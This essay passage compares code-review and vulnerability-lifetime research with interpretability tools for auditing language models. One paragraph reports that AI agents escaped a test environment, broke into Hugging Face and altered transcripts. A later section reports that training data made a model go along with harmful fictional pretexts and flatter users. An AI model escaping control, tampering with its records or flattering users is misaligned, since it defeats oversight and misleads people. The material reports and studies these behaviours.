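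The warning seems to have helped, but some of these people might have found the vulnerability on a second reading anyway. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by giving separate groups different instructions. The 150 participants reviewed about 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted vulnerabilities. It wrote users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

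One group received no instructions about security. Another was asked to look for security problems. Two more groups received the same request and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items, and the other's had seven, all of which applied to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging vulnerability | Found the MD5 vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
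| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues reported that asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the probability of detection eightfold, but this figure is an odds ratio of about eight. The probability rose a little more than fourfold. Across both vulnerabilities, the uninstructed group made 8 of a possible 66 discoveries (12 per cent), and the group given only the request made 44 of a possible 82 (54 per cent).

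One instruction still produced a large gain. If reviewers work independently, about 20 uninstructed reviewers are needed to match one instructed reviewer's chance of finding the logging vulnerability, and about four to match it for MD5. The figure of 20 is very uncertain because only one uninstructed reviewer found the logging vulnerability.

The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even though both covered the planted vulnerabilities. They may still have a modest benefit, since the groups were small and the one with the short list did best on MD5. But a checklist cannot replace the knowledge needed to recognise a vulnerability. One participant with a checklist looked at the use of MD5 and judged it a good choice.

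Both experiments used short pieces of code that contained a vulnerability. Most changes in a real project do not contain one, so reviewers who always look for security problems might report many false findings. Neither experiment shows how many there would be.

### General and specific experience

The findings on experience are largely consistent once we separate general experience, such as years of work, from practice with a particular kind of flaw or piece of code. Experienced developers did no better in Edmundson and colleagues' experiment, and frequent reviewers did slightly worse at Chromium OS, but reviewers with security experience were associated with safer files in Chromium.

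In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, the number of years someone had worked as a developer or used Java had no significant effect on how well they did. Most participants had worked professionally for at least three years, however, so these results do not show that a complete beginner would do just as well. People who reviewed code more often did better in the 2021 experiment but not in the 2022 one.

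There is more support for specific experience. The Chromium result is one example, and reviewers at Chromium OS also did better with files they had often reviewed. In the 2021 experiment, people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code were more likely to find the planted one. In the 2022 experiment, the same habit helped reviewers find the logging vulnerability but did not significantly help them find the MD5 one. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logging vulnerability worked for a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

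Practice with ordinary bugs does not fully prepare someone to find vulnerabilities, probably because the two often occur in different places. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015), in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, examined 374,686 bugs and 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium and found only a weak association between them. Relative to their size, the files with the most bugs were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities.

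Being told what to look for takes only a moment, unlike either kind of experience, and it helps people use knowledge they already have. Several participants who found the textbook vulnerability only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to think about security. But 45 of the 66 people who reviewed code with the negative-number vulnerability never found it, even when they knew that something was wrong.

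The chance of confirming a flaw is the product of five chances. An instruction mainly raises one of them, the chance that the reviewer looks in the right place. Specific experience can raise that chance and the chance of recognising the flaw, but general experience does not reliably raise either.

### A developer with an unfamiliar tool

Petra, the developer at the insurance broker, has an interpretability tool she has never used and a model that gives in to confident customers. Suppose she has ten years of experience as a web programmer. That experience may help her install the tool, but the code-review studies give little reason to think it will help her find the flaw.

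Specific experience would help more. If she had seen another chatbot agree with a customer who was wrong, she would probably test her own model for the same behaviour and recognise a bad answer. This experience need not involve interpretability. A claims handler who has spent years dealing with mistaken customers might think of the right test before a programmer does.

An instruction would be the easiest help to provide. Petra's forty questions were all neutral. A note in the tool's manual suggesting that she try false claims about what a policy covers would lead her directly to the flaw. A vaguer request to look for anything unsafe would probably help less, just as the vague warning in the 2021 experiment helped few people notice the missing check for negative numbers.

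These predictions may be too optimistic about the tool. The reviewers in the experiments could read the code, but Petra has never practiced reading a diagram of a model's internal activity. The right instruction might lead her to the right diagram, and she might still miss the flaw, like the reviewer who looked at MD5 and approved it. She might do better by comparing the model's answer with the policy, which she already knows how to read.

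Instructions also work only for flaws that somebody has already thought of. A thousand developers in different trades, with different customers and different ideas of what counts as a wrong answer, may still find more of the flaws nobody has anticipated than a small team with excellent instructions.

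## Where reviewers look, and how long unseen defects last

Publishing a program's source code allows everyone to read it but doesn't make anyone do so. In terms of the five steps, it brings the chance of access close to 1 but may leave the chance of looking in the right place close to 0. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) quotes Levy, an early critic of the many-eyes claim, who granted in 2000 that the source code was available and then asked, "But is anyone reading it?"

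Open-source projects keep a dated record of every change, which lets researchers answer part of Levy's question. They can count the people who worked on a program and estimate how long each vulnerability existed before somebody fixed it. They have found that vulnerabilities often last for years in code that anyone could have read.

### The Heartbleed vulnerability

OpenSSL is a code library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. On 31 December 2011 its developers added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the one at the other end of a connection is still there. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back.

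Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that OpenSSL used a message's stated length without checking it. If an attacker sent a one-byte message and stated that it was 65,535 bytes long, the server would reply with that byte and the next 65,534 bytes in its memory. Those bytes might contain another visitor's password or the private key that protects the site's traffic. The attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that one researcher needed 2.5 million requests to obtain a private key and another needed 100,000. To fix the flaw, OpenSSL's developers added a check that discards any message shorter than its stated length.

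The heartbeat feature reached users on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the security consultancy Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. The OpenSSL team announced it and released a fix on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited. In traffic recorded at four sites, they saw no attempt to exploit the flaw before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it and came from almost 700 sources.

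Raymond expected users to find defects by stressing a program in many different ways, but ordinary use didn't reveal Heartbleed, because a computer that stated the right length got the right reply. Finding the flaw required reading the code closely or deliberately sending a false length, and the people who eventually found it were security professionals.

Hardly anyone had the job of looking for flaws in OpenSSL. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* reports that 11 developers gave much of their time to the project. The foundation that handled its contracts employed one developer full time and had received $2,000 in donations in the previous year. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the foundation, told CNN that the regular contributors together did the work of perhaps two full-time employees. He said most of the funding came from customers who wanted particular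 features, and none of it paid for code review (CNN report, reproduced on the BreachExchange mailing list). Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, puts the number of full-time developers at zero. He adds that almost 1,500 reported issues were still open, so even people who reported a problem had little chance of a response.

Marquess still defended Linus's law, telling Communications of the ACM that it was valid but depended on there being "enough eyes", and that visible code is no help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Raymond's careful version of the claim also required a large base of co-developers as well as testers. OpenSSL had an enormous number of users but very few co-developers. Heartbleed is therefore good evidence that a program can run on a billion devices and have hardly any reviewers, though it provides little evidence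 about what a thousand reviewers would have found.

The developers also seem to have stopped using Coverity, a static analysis tool. It scanned OpenSSL in 2006, and they fixed several of the bugs it detected. Walden found that their notes on changes don't mention Coverity between January 2009 and May 2014, a month after the Heartbleed announcement. The developers added the flawed code during this gap. Regular scans might have missed it anyway. Walden cites work by Kupsch and Miller on why such tools have difficulty finding vulnerabilities like Heartbleed.

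### OpenSSL after money and staff arrived

Soon after Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support important open-source projects. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. In June 2014 the project had listed a lack of code review among its problems, and from July a member of the core team had to review and approve every change.

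The team also made the code easier to review. They deleted 315 files, many of them obsolete, and rewrote the rest in a single style. By 2019 they had more than tripled the number of automated tests.

Walden counted the vulnerabilities that people reported before, during and after this period:

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
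| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014–2016, 86 were in code that predated Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, people had found 150 vulnerabilities in that older code, 57 per cent of them in the last three years. Someone who judged OpenSSL by its record in 2013 would have thought it much safer than it was. Walden concludes that a small number of known vulnerabilities may simply mean that a project makes little effort to find them.

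The rise was less steep than the table suggests. OpenSSL began recording vulnerabilities only in 2002, and in the four years before Heartbleed the average was already seven a year. Compared with that average, the yearly number rose a little more than fourfold and then fell back to about the same level, though the vulnerabilities were less severe. The fall could mean that reviewers had found most of what they could, or that they were looking less hard. Developers were still making many changes and running automated tests, which favours the first explanation, but nobody measured how many hours reviewers spent searching.

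The number of contributors to OpenSSL grew much faster than the amount of work. Walden counted 51 people who had changed the code before Heartbleed and 554 who did so afterwards, up to the end of 2019. But 331 of the 554 made only one change each, and the other 223 made 97.5 per cent of the 13,238 changes. The monthly figures show the growth in activity better. In a typical month, the number of contributors rose from about 7 to about 21, and the number of changes also roughly tripled. A minority of contributors did most of the work, much as a small minority of bounty hunters earn a large share of the rewards.

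Money, staff, publicity and better tools all arrived at around the same time, so it is hard to say which of them exposed the old vulnerabilities. Only sixteen of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports name the technique that found the problem. All sixteen name fuzzing, and nine name OSS-Fuzz, a service Google runs for open-source projects. Only one report credits the team that carried out the initiative's audit. These reports may not be typical, since someone who finds a vulnerability by reading the code may see no reason to name a technique. Still, automated testing clearly found some of the vulnerabilities, and people had to set it up and deal with the results.

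### Estimating a vulnerability's lifetime from version history

Heartbleed's consequences were unusual, but vulnerabilities often last longer than it did. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 open-source projects and matched each of 5,914 vulnerabilities from a public catalogue to the change or changes that fixed it.

A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. The fix has a date, but the start is harder to find. Version-control software records when someone last changed each line. The researchers looked up this date for the lines that a fix removed and for certain lines next to the code that it added. These lines often came from several earlier changes, so the researchers took a weighted average of the dates:

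estimated start = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here dᵢ is the date of an earlier change and bᵢ is the number of times the search led back to it. Suppose the search from a January 2016 fix leads back three times to a change from January 2010 and once to a change from January 2014. The estimated start is January 2011, and the estimated lifetime is five years.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days, and the estimates were 117 days too long on average. An estimate for a single vulnerability could be wrong by several years, but errors in opposite directions largely cancel out when averaged. With a hundred vulnerabilities, the estimated average should usually be within about six months of the true average.

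The table gives the results for seven of the projects and for all the vulnerabilities together:

| Project | Average lifetime (days) | Average (years) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 2.1 | 585 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 3.7 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 4.7 | 1,364 |
| Apache web server | 1,900 | 5.2 | 1,576 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 7.1 | 2,509 |
| PHP | 2,872 | 7.9 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump, a network-monitoring program | 3,169 | 8.7 | 3,236 |
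| All vulnerabilities | 1,501 | 4.1 | 1,078 |

Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most notorious vulnerability, was in the code for 828 days, from the end of 2011 to April 2014. That is less than a third of the average for vulnerabilities in the project.

A vulnerability can't be older than the code it is in, and Chromium is much younger than OpenSSL or PHP. The differences in the table therefore can't be put down to the number of people examining each project alone, even though Chromium has Google's staff and a bounty programme and OpenSSL had almost nobody for most of its history. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes closely track the average age of a project's code, and they advise against comparing projects by lifetime alone. They suggest comparing the age of a project's vulnerable code with the age of all its code. Vulnerable code was younger on average, which suggests that looking for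 vulnerabilities does some good.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of vulnerabilities that last longer than t days is e^(−t/1,501). Half last longer than 1,041 days, and about 9 per cent last longer than ten years. Under this distribution, developers have about a 2 per cent chance of fixing a vulnerability in the next month, whether it is one day old or five years old. If this is right, the fact that code has been public for five years is not very reassuring.

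The type of vulnerability made no significant difference to its lifetime within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers at Chromium OS caught some types far more often than others, but their result concerns an earlier stage. Reviewers may catch most of the conspicuous vulnerabilities before release, leaving mainly inconspicuous ones of every type for others to find later.

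Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for an effect of modern fuzzers, which became common in open-source projects around 2016. They expected lifetimes to rise at first, as fuzzers exposed very old vulnerabilities, and then to fall as fuzzers caught new ones early. In the Linux kernel, the lifetimes of memory errors, which fuzzers are best at finding, followed the same trend as those of other vulnerabilities. Fuzzing was still useful, since one fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs. Most of these bugs never entered the public catalogue, so the study could not count them.

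The history of the kernel's USB code suggests another reason. A researcher found a batch of vulnerabilities there by fuzzing in 2017, and another batch in 2019. A different team then found more with a new fuzzer that imitated USB devices. After the first round, the code had been tested with only one method, applied in one way. Some of the kernel's memory errors lasted more than 13 years, including two in USB drivers that syzkaller eventually exposed.

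### OpenBSD over 22 years

OpenSSL had few reviewers, but many defects can remain even after skilled people review the code, as OpenBSD shows. The operating system's developers have long made security a priority, and before version 2.2 they audited it extensively for vulnerabilities and repaired many. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter started with the next version, 2.3, and followed the system for seven and a half years, from May 1998 to November 2005.

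People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, of which 87 (62 per cent) had been there since the start. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of these 87. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3, so the old code had roughly its proportionate share of the vulnerabilities and was not necessarily worse than the new code.

Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the intervals between reports and estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original vulnerabilities by the end of the period, which implies that about 42 remained. But the model assumes that reports slowed because fewer vulnerabilities were left to find. As Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, vulnerability reports do not record how many people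 searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Reports would also have slowed if half the searchers had lost interest in OpenBSD.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 2020 and collected 263 vulnerabilities. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in almost every release. In newly added code it fluctuated without a clear trend, so the researchers concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. OpenBSD seems to have improved mainly because people kept finding and removing old vulnerabilities. The most recent releases may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their vulnerabilities.

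Half of the vulnerabilities in this longer study lasted more than 477 days. That is much shorter than 2.6 years, but the two figures measure different things. Shi and colleagues included vulnerabilities from every release and, for this estimate, dated each one from the newest line its fix changed. Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date whenever they were in doubt.

The figures for Firefox differ even more. Shi and colleagues report a median lifetime of 308 days, compared with 1,082 days in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study. Much of the gap probably comes from the starting dates, since Shi and colleagues dated anything older than Firefox 4.0 to that release, in March 2011. An estimate of how long vulnerabilities last therefore means little without the rule used to set the starting date.

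### The vulnerabilities that nobody has found

All these lifetimes come from vulnerabilities that somebody found. An undiscovered vulnerability has no fix to trace back from, so it can't be included in the average, even though it may have lasted the longest. Statisticians call such data right censored because observation stops before every case has ended.

Suppose developers added ten vulnerabilities to a program in 2010. Reviewers found six of them after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, so the average lifetime of those six is 3 years. In 2026 the other four are still there after 16 years. The average for all ten is at least 8.2 years, but a researcher who studies only fixed vulnerabilities would report 3.

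Suppose that a new tool exposes one of the remaining four. The average lifetime of the found vulnerabilities rises from 3 years to almost 5, even though the program has become safer. This makes trends hard to interpret. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of vulnerabilities developers fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year. Developers might be catching up with a backlog of old vulnerabilities, or they might be introducing new ones as fast as ever while the code ages. The researchers thought the second explanation more likely, because the distribution of lifetimes stayed exponential as the average rose.

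Censoring also weakens their conclusion that all the vulnerabilities in a project are about equally hard to find. Vulnerabilities in a blind spot that all reviewers share would never appear in the data, so the ones reviewers did find could look equally difficult even if the program contained others that were much harder to find.

Some problems are noticed long before they are publicly disclosed as vulnerabilities. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues examined 20,951 vulnerabilities that had left an earlier trace on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as a bug report or a proposed fix. For 3,228 of them (15.4 per cent), at least a year passed between the first trace and publication in the national vulnerability database. In a sample of 94 such cases, the median time to fix the problem was 9 days, but the median time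 to disclose it was 619 days. The reasons included late reporting to the database and developers misjudging how serious the problem was. Unlike the lifetimes above, this delay begins after somebody has noticed the problem.

It would be even harder to measure how long a model flaw has lasted. Training adjusts a model's weights together, so nobody can trace a flaw to a line that someone added on a certain date. If the developer has kept earlier versions of the model, it could give them all the same prompts and see when the behaviour first appeared. Petra could compare her model with the original in this way. If the original also gives in to confident customers, the firm's emails did not create the flaw.

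### Open and closed software compared

If public code attracted enough reviewers to make a large difference, we might expect open programs to have a better security record than closed ones. Schryen compared eight open and nine closed packages, pairing them by purpose where he could, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer and OpenOffice with Microsoft Office. He looked at how severe the published vulnerabilities were, how they accumulated over time, and how many the makers had left unfixed.

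He found no statistically significant difference in severity. In the typical open package, the median severity was 5.7 out of 10 and 30 per cent of vulnerabilities were highly severe, compared with 6.8 and 46 per cent in the typical closed one. Both differences favour open software, and the second was close to significant (p = 0.06). With only 17 packages, the test could easily miss a real difference of moderate size, so the result does not show that open and closed software are equally safe.

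The typical open package had no fix for 17.6 per cent of its published vulnerabilities, compared with 30.4 per cent for the typical closed one, but closed products varied greatly. Microsoft had left 4 per cent unfixed in Office 2003 and 66 per cent in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concluded that a maker's policy matters more than whether its code is public. He also found no difference in how vulnerabilities accumulated between open projects that accepted changes from any volunteer (Raymond's "bazaar") and those that kept tighter control (his "cathedral").

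The study could not test the many-eyes claim directly. It left out undisclosed vulnerabilities, and Schryen had no measure of how many people examined each package. Firefox 2 had 167 published vulnerabilities and Internet Explorer 7 had 74, but Firefox's higher count may only mean that more people examined it. In 12 of the 17 packages, published vulnerabilities accumulated at a steady rate, with no sign that reviewers were running out of vulnerabilities to find.

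### Old code and AI-assisted audits

By late 2026, reviewers could also use AI models that read code. Suppose a team uses one to audit PHP and finds two vulnerabilities of average age for that project. Both would have been in the code for nearly eight years.

Anyone could have read the code during that time, so greater access would not explain the discovery. The change would be that somebody decided to audit the code and had a more capable tool. We could not tell from the discovery alone how much each contributed, because a team of experts without AI might have found the same vulnerabilities if someone had paid them to spend long enough on the code. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give similar auditors the same code and the same amount of time, and let only some of them use AI.

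AI may matter most because it reduces the money and volunteer time needed for code review. OpenSSL had no money for code review in 2013, and few volunteers want to spend their free time reading old encryption code. An AI model can review files that no volunteer would choose to read. But someone still has to choose the program, pay for the audit and check the results. Auditors have good reason to start with software as widely used as PHP, and they may take much longer to reach an obscure library that thousands of other programs depend on. Cheaper audits can also overwhelm a small team with reports, and attackers can use the same models.

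AI tools can also search the discussions around code. Sridharkumar and colleagues tested existing vulnerability detectors on 2,402 of the cases in which disclosure had taken a year or more. Together the detectors caught 1,059 of them, or 44 per cent, and each was good at catching a different group. They then built a detector that also uses bug reports, proposed changes and summaries written by a language model, and it caught 14 per cent more. The useful evidence for these cases was often already public, in discussions that nobody had recognised as security-related.

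OpenSSL's recovery is better evidence for paying people to look for flaws than for giving everyone a tool. People found its old vulnerabilities in large numbers only after they had money, time and automated tests. Releasing a free interpretability tool is roughly like publishing OpenSSL's code, at least for models whose weights are available. A company that wants outsiders to find flaws in a model might therefore learn more by paying a few people to examine it for a year than by attracting another ten thousand downloads of its tool.

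## What interpretability tools show, and which models they reach

Anyone who downloads a model's weights needs a tool to interpret them, whereas OpenSSL's code can be read directly. The tools show different things, and all of them require some judgement from the user.

### Five kinds of tool

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers and computes 2,304 numbers per token at each one, so a 20-token question produces about 1.2 million numbers. Suppose Petra, the developer at the insurance broker, tells her model that she is sure a policy covers flood damage and asks it to confirm this. The policy excludes floods, but the model answers yes because of something in the numbers it computed.

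A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the numbers as a short list of features, each ideally standing for one concept. It approximates the activity h for one token as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction that represents one feature, each f is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. There may be many thousands of features, but nearly all have a strength of zero for any given token. Petra enters her question and gets back the active features, their strengths and a short label for each. Another language model usually writes the labels after reading the texts that activate each feature most. If a feature is labelled "agreement", Petra has to judge whether the label fits those texts. She also has to judge whether the feature affected the answer, since a feature can be active without affecting it.

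An attribution graph helps Petra more with the second question. Anthropic's free library, circuit-tracer, draws these graphs using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate what part of a layer computes. Petra enters her question and picks the word she wants to explain, "yes". The software estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to that word, drops the weak contributions and draws the rest as a network. She then groups related features and follows the links back towards her question. One path may start from the policy's wording and another from her confident tone, and she has to decide which explains the answer.

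With steering, she changes the activity and watches what happens. She supplies a prompt, a direction v and a strength α, and the software adds the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The direction can come from an SAE feature, or from the average difference in activity between two sets of texts, such as replies that agree and replies that disagree. Petra gets back a new answer to compare with the old one. She has to choose α, because a small value may change nothing and a large one may produce nonsense. She also has to interpret the change. If subtracting the agreement direction makes the model contradict even customers who are right, she has made it disagree more in general but hasn't learned why it ignored the policy.

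A model's last step turns the final layer's activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers. Petra picks a position in the text and gets a ranked list of tokens for each layer, so she might see "yes" reach the top halfway through the layers. She has to decide which tokens reflect a step towards the answer and which are noise.

Anthropic's researchers have improved on this with the Jacobian lens, which first applies an average of how small changes at one layer affect later activity. Some text positions make that average very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly discards the worst of these positions and filters out spurious tokens. They found that this version shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

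Natural language autoencoders give the most readable output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns the activity for a token into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Petra would choose a token and read a passage of ordinary English. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so she has to judge whether the passage is true. The researchers checked their main examples with independent methods, but a developer with a deadline may not.

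How much a tool reveals also depends on how the model acquired its flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes models in which researchers had planted the same behaviour. The logit lens and steering consistently revealed less about that behaviour when the researchers generated the training data differently. Petra could therefore use a tool correctly and find little, even if it had worked well on a similar flaw in another model.

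### What specialists think of the tools

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change in its priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus mainly on understanding networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team does not think the tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

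This cautious verdict comes from people with full access to their company's models and years of practice. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven co-authors, described a similar shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems.

Most of these tools study a simplified copy of the model's activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, reported that when researchers replaced the activity at one layer with the best SAE's approximation of it, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs may have improved since then, but a flaw could still lie in the part of the activity they leave out.

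Some researchers think the copy is unnecessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of weights, and that the field misread the early evidence against this. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, traced the drink-driving answer to a single neuron, which fits this view. Cammarata presents the view as a working hypothesis. If it is right, a reviewer could study the model itself.

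### How developers get the tools

Many of the tools are free. Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, lets anyone generate attribution graphs in a browser without writing code. It also hosts a demonstration of the improved Jacobian lens on an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Google has released SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their autoencoders for popular open-weight models.

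Free tools still take time to learn, while commercial platforms hand much of the skilled work to an AI agent. The agent could make a user more likely to look in the right place, but the user still has to say which behaviour is unwanted. Goodfire's Silico costs $1,000 a month per seat, so a team of five would pay $60,000 a year. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers. Companies can't sign up directly and have to request access through Goodfire's product page.

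It is hard to say how many people use these tools, because Anthropic gave no number of users when it released its library and Goodfire's product page gives none for Silico. The many-eyes claim depends on the number of reviewers, and the number of users would at least set an upper limit on that.

In the third arrangement, the company that owns the model brings in specialists, as OpenAI did with Goodfire and three other organisations in November 2026. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and when assessors may publish. Goodfire's links to both OpenAI and a competitor show why such rules are necessary. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI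 had caused security breaches. Goodfire's backers include Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

### Which models outsiders can inspect

All five kinds of tool need white-box access, so what an outsider can do depends on what the developer releases:

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Send prompts and read the replies | GPT-6 Astra |
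| Weights | Read and change internal activity | Gemma-2-2b |
| Weights, training data and saved stages of training | Also trace behaviour to its source and repeat the training | Olmo 3 |

The strongest models are in the first row. Models with published weights are not far behind in ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading ones. But a flaw in DeepSeek's model may not exist in OpenAI's, and even a thousand people with free tools cannot check whether it does.

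White-box access matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Black-box reviewers therefore see less of how these models reason, and outsiders cannot use white-box tools on them.

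Having the weights may not be enough either. At two bytes per weight, Gemma-2-2b takes up about 5 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer, while a model with a trillion weights takes 2,000 gigabytes and needs a rack of specialised machines. Someone must also train a separate SAE, transcoder or natural language autoencoder for each model. Petra can download one for the original version of her model, but training on her firm's emails has since changed the weights, so the tool may describe the altered model less accurately.

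Even investigators inside a company can lack access to the model they are investigating. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that spent six days on site. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways. It could not prompt the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry notes that the word "interpretability" does not appear in METR's 91-page report.

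### Goodfire's search through Ai2's training data

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, releases the weights of its Olmo 3 models along with the training recipes, the models saved at intermediate stages, a standard set of tests, and Dolci, the dataset it used for preference training. Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Preference training makes a model more likely to respond in the preferred way, but the pairs don't include an explanation of why one response is better.

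A team from Goodfire used this material to look for flaws before they reached the finished model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about the best solution to this kind of training:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x before training, and π*(y|x) is the probability afterwards. The reward r is higher for responses that the data favour, and β limits how far training moves the model.

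Suppose two answers are equally helpful and equally likely, but one flatters the user. If the preferred responses in the data happen to flatter more often, flattery may unintentionally add 1 to an answer's reward. With β = 1, the flattering answer becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other, which gives it a 73 per cent chance of being chosen between the two. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every flattering answer brings that chance back to 50 per cent.

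The researchers therefore looked for concepts that were more common in one set of responses than the other. They ran the pairs through a model that had not yet had preference training and used an SAE to record the active features. They then subtracted each feature's strength in the rejected response from its strength in the preferred one. A positive difference means that training is likely to encourage the concept. Goodfire's online viewer for Dolci repeats the calculation on each half of the data and treats a difference that changes sign between the halves as probable noise. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the model later learned (R² = 0.9).

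The most serious flaw was that preference training made the models more likely to comply when a user presented a harmful request as fiction, though it also improved their general abilities. One model refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a thriller before training but tried to help afterward. Goodfire traced part of the change to training pairs in which the preferred response went along with a fictional pretext and the rejected one refused. When the researchers corrected for these pairs, the model refused again, and its abilities still improved by a similar amount.

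The search also found three stranger behaviors. The trained model invented web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and wrote enthusiastic stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. An ordinary test for flattery had shown almost no overall change, because the flattery increased only in narrow contexts. Goodfire could only partly reduce the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

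To test the method, the researchers deliberately added references to goblins to some of the training responses. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, including answers on unrelated subjects. The method identified the cause, and corrections greatly reduced the mentions. The method can therefore find a strong, unusual signal, though many natural flaws produce weaker ones.

Other work supports the finding about harmful requests. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that preference training made a small Olmo 3 model less safe. In an earlier study of OLMo 2, Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution*, removing the preference pairs responsible for harmful compliance and retraining reduced it by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78 per cent, which suggests that many of them had been labelled the wrong way round.

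But refusal may be unusually easy to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which examined an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training, found that many behaviours came back even when the model was trained on only a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. Refusal was the main exception. The paper's tentative explanation is that the other behaviours do not come from a few examples, and that training brings them out by making the model act like an assistant. Petra's flaw might therefore not come from any identifiable set of emails.

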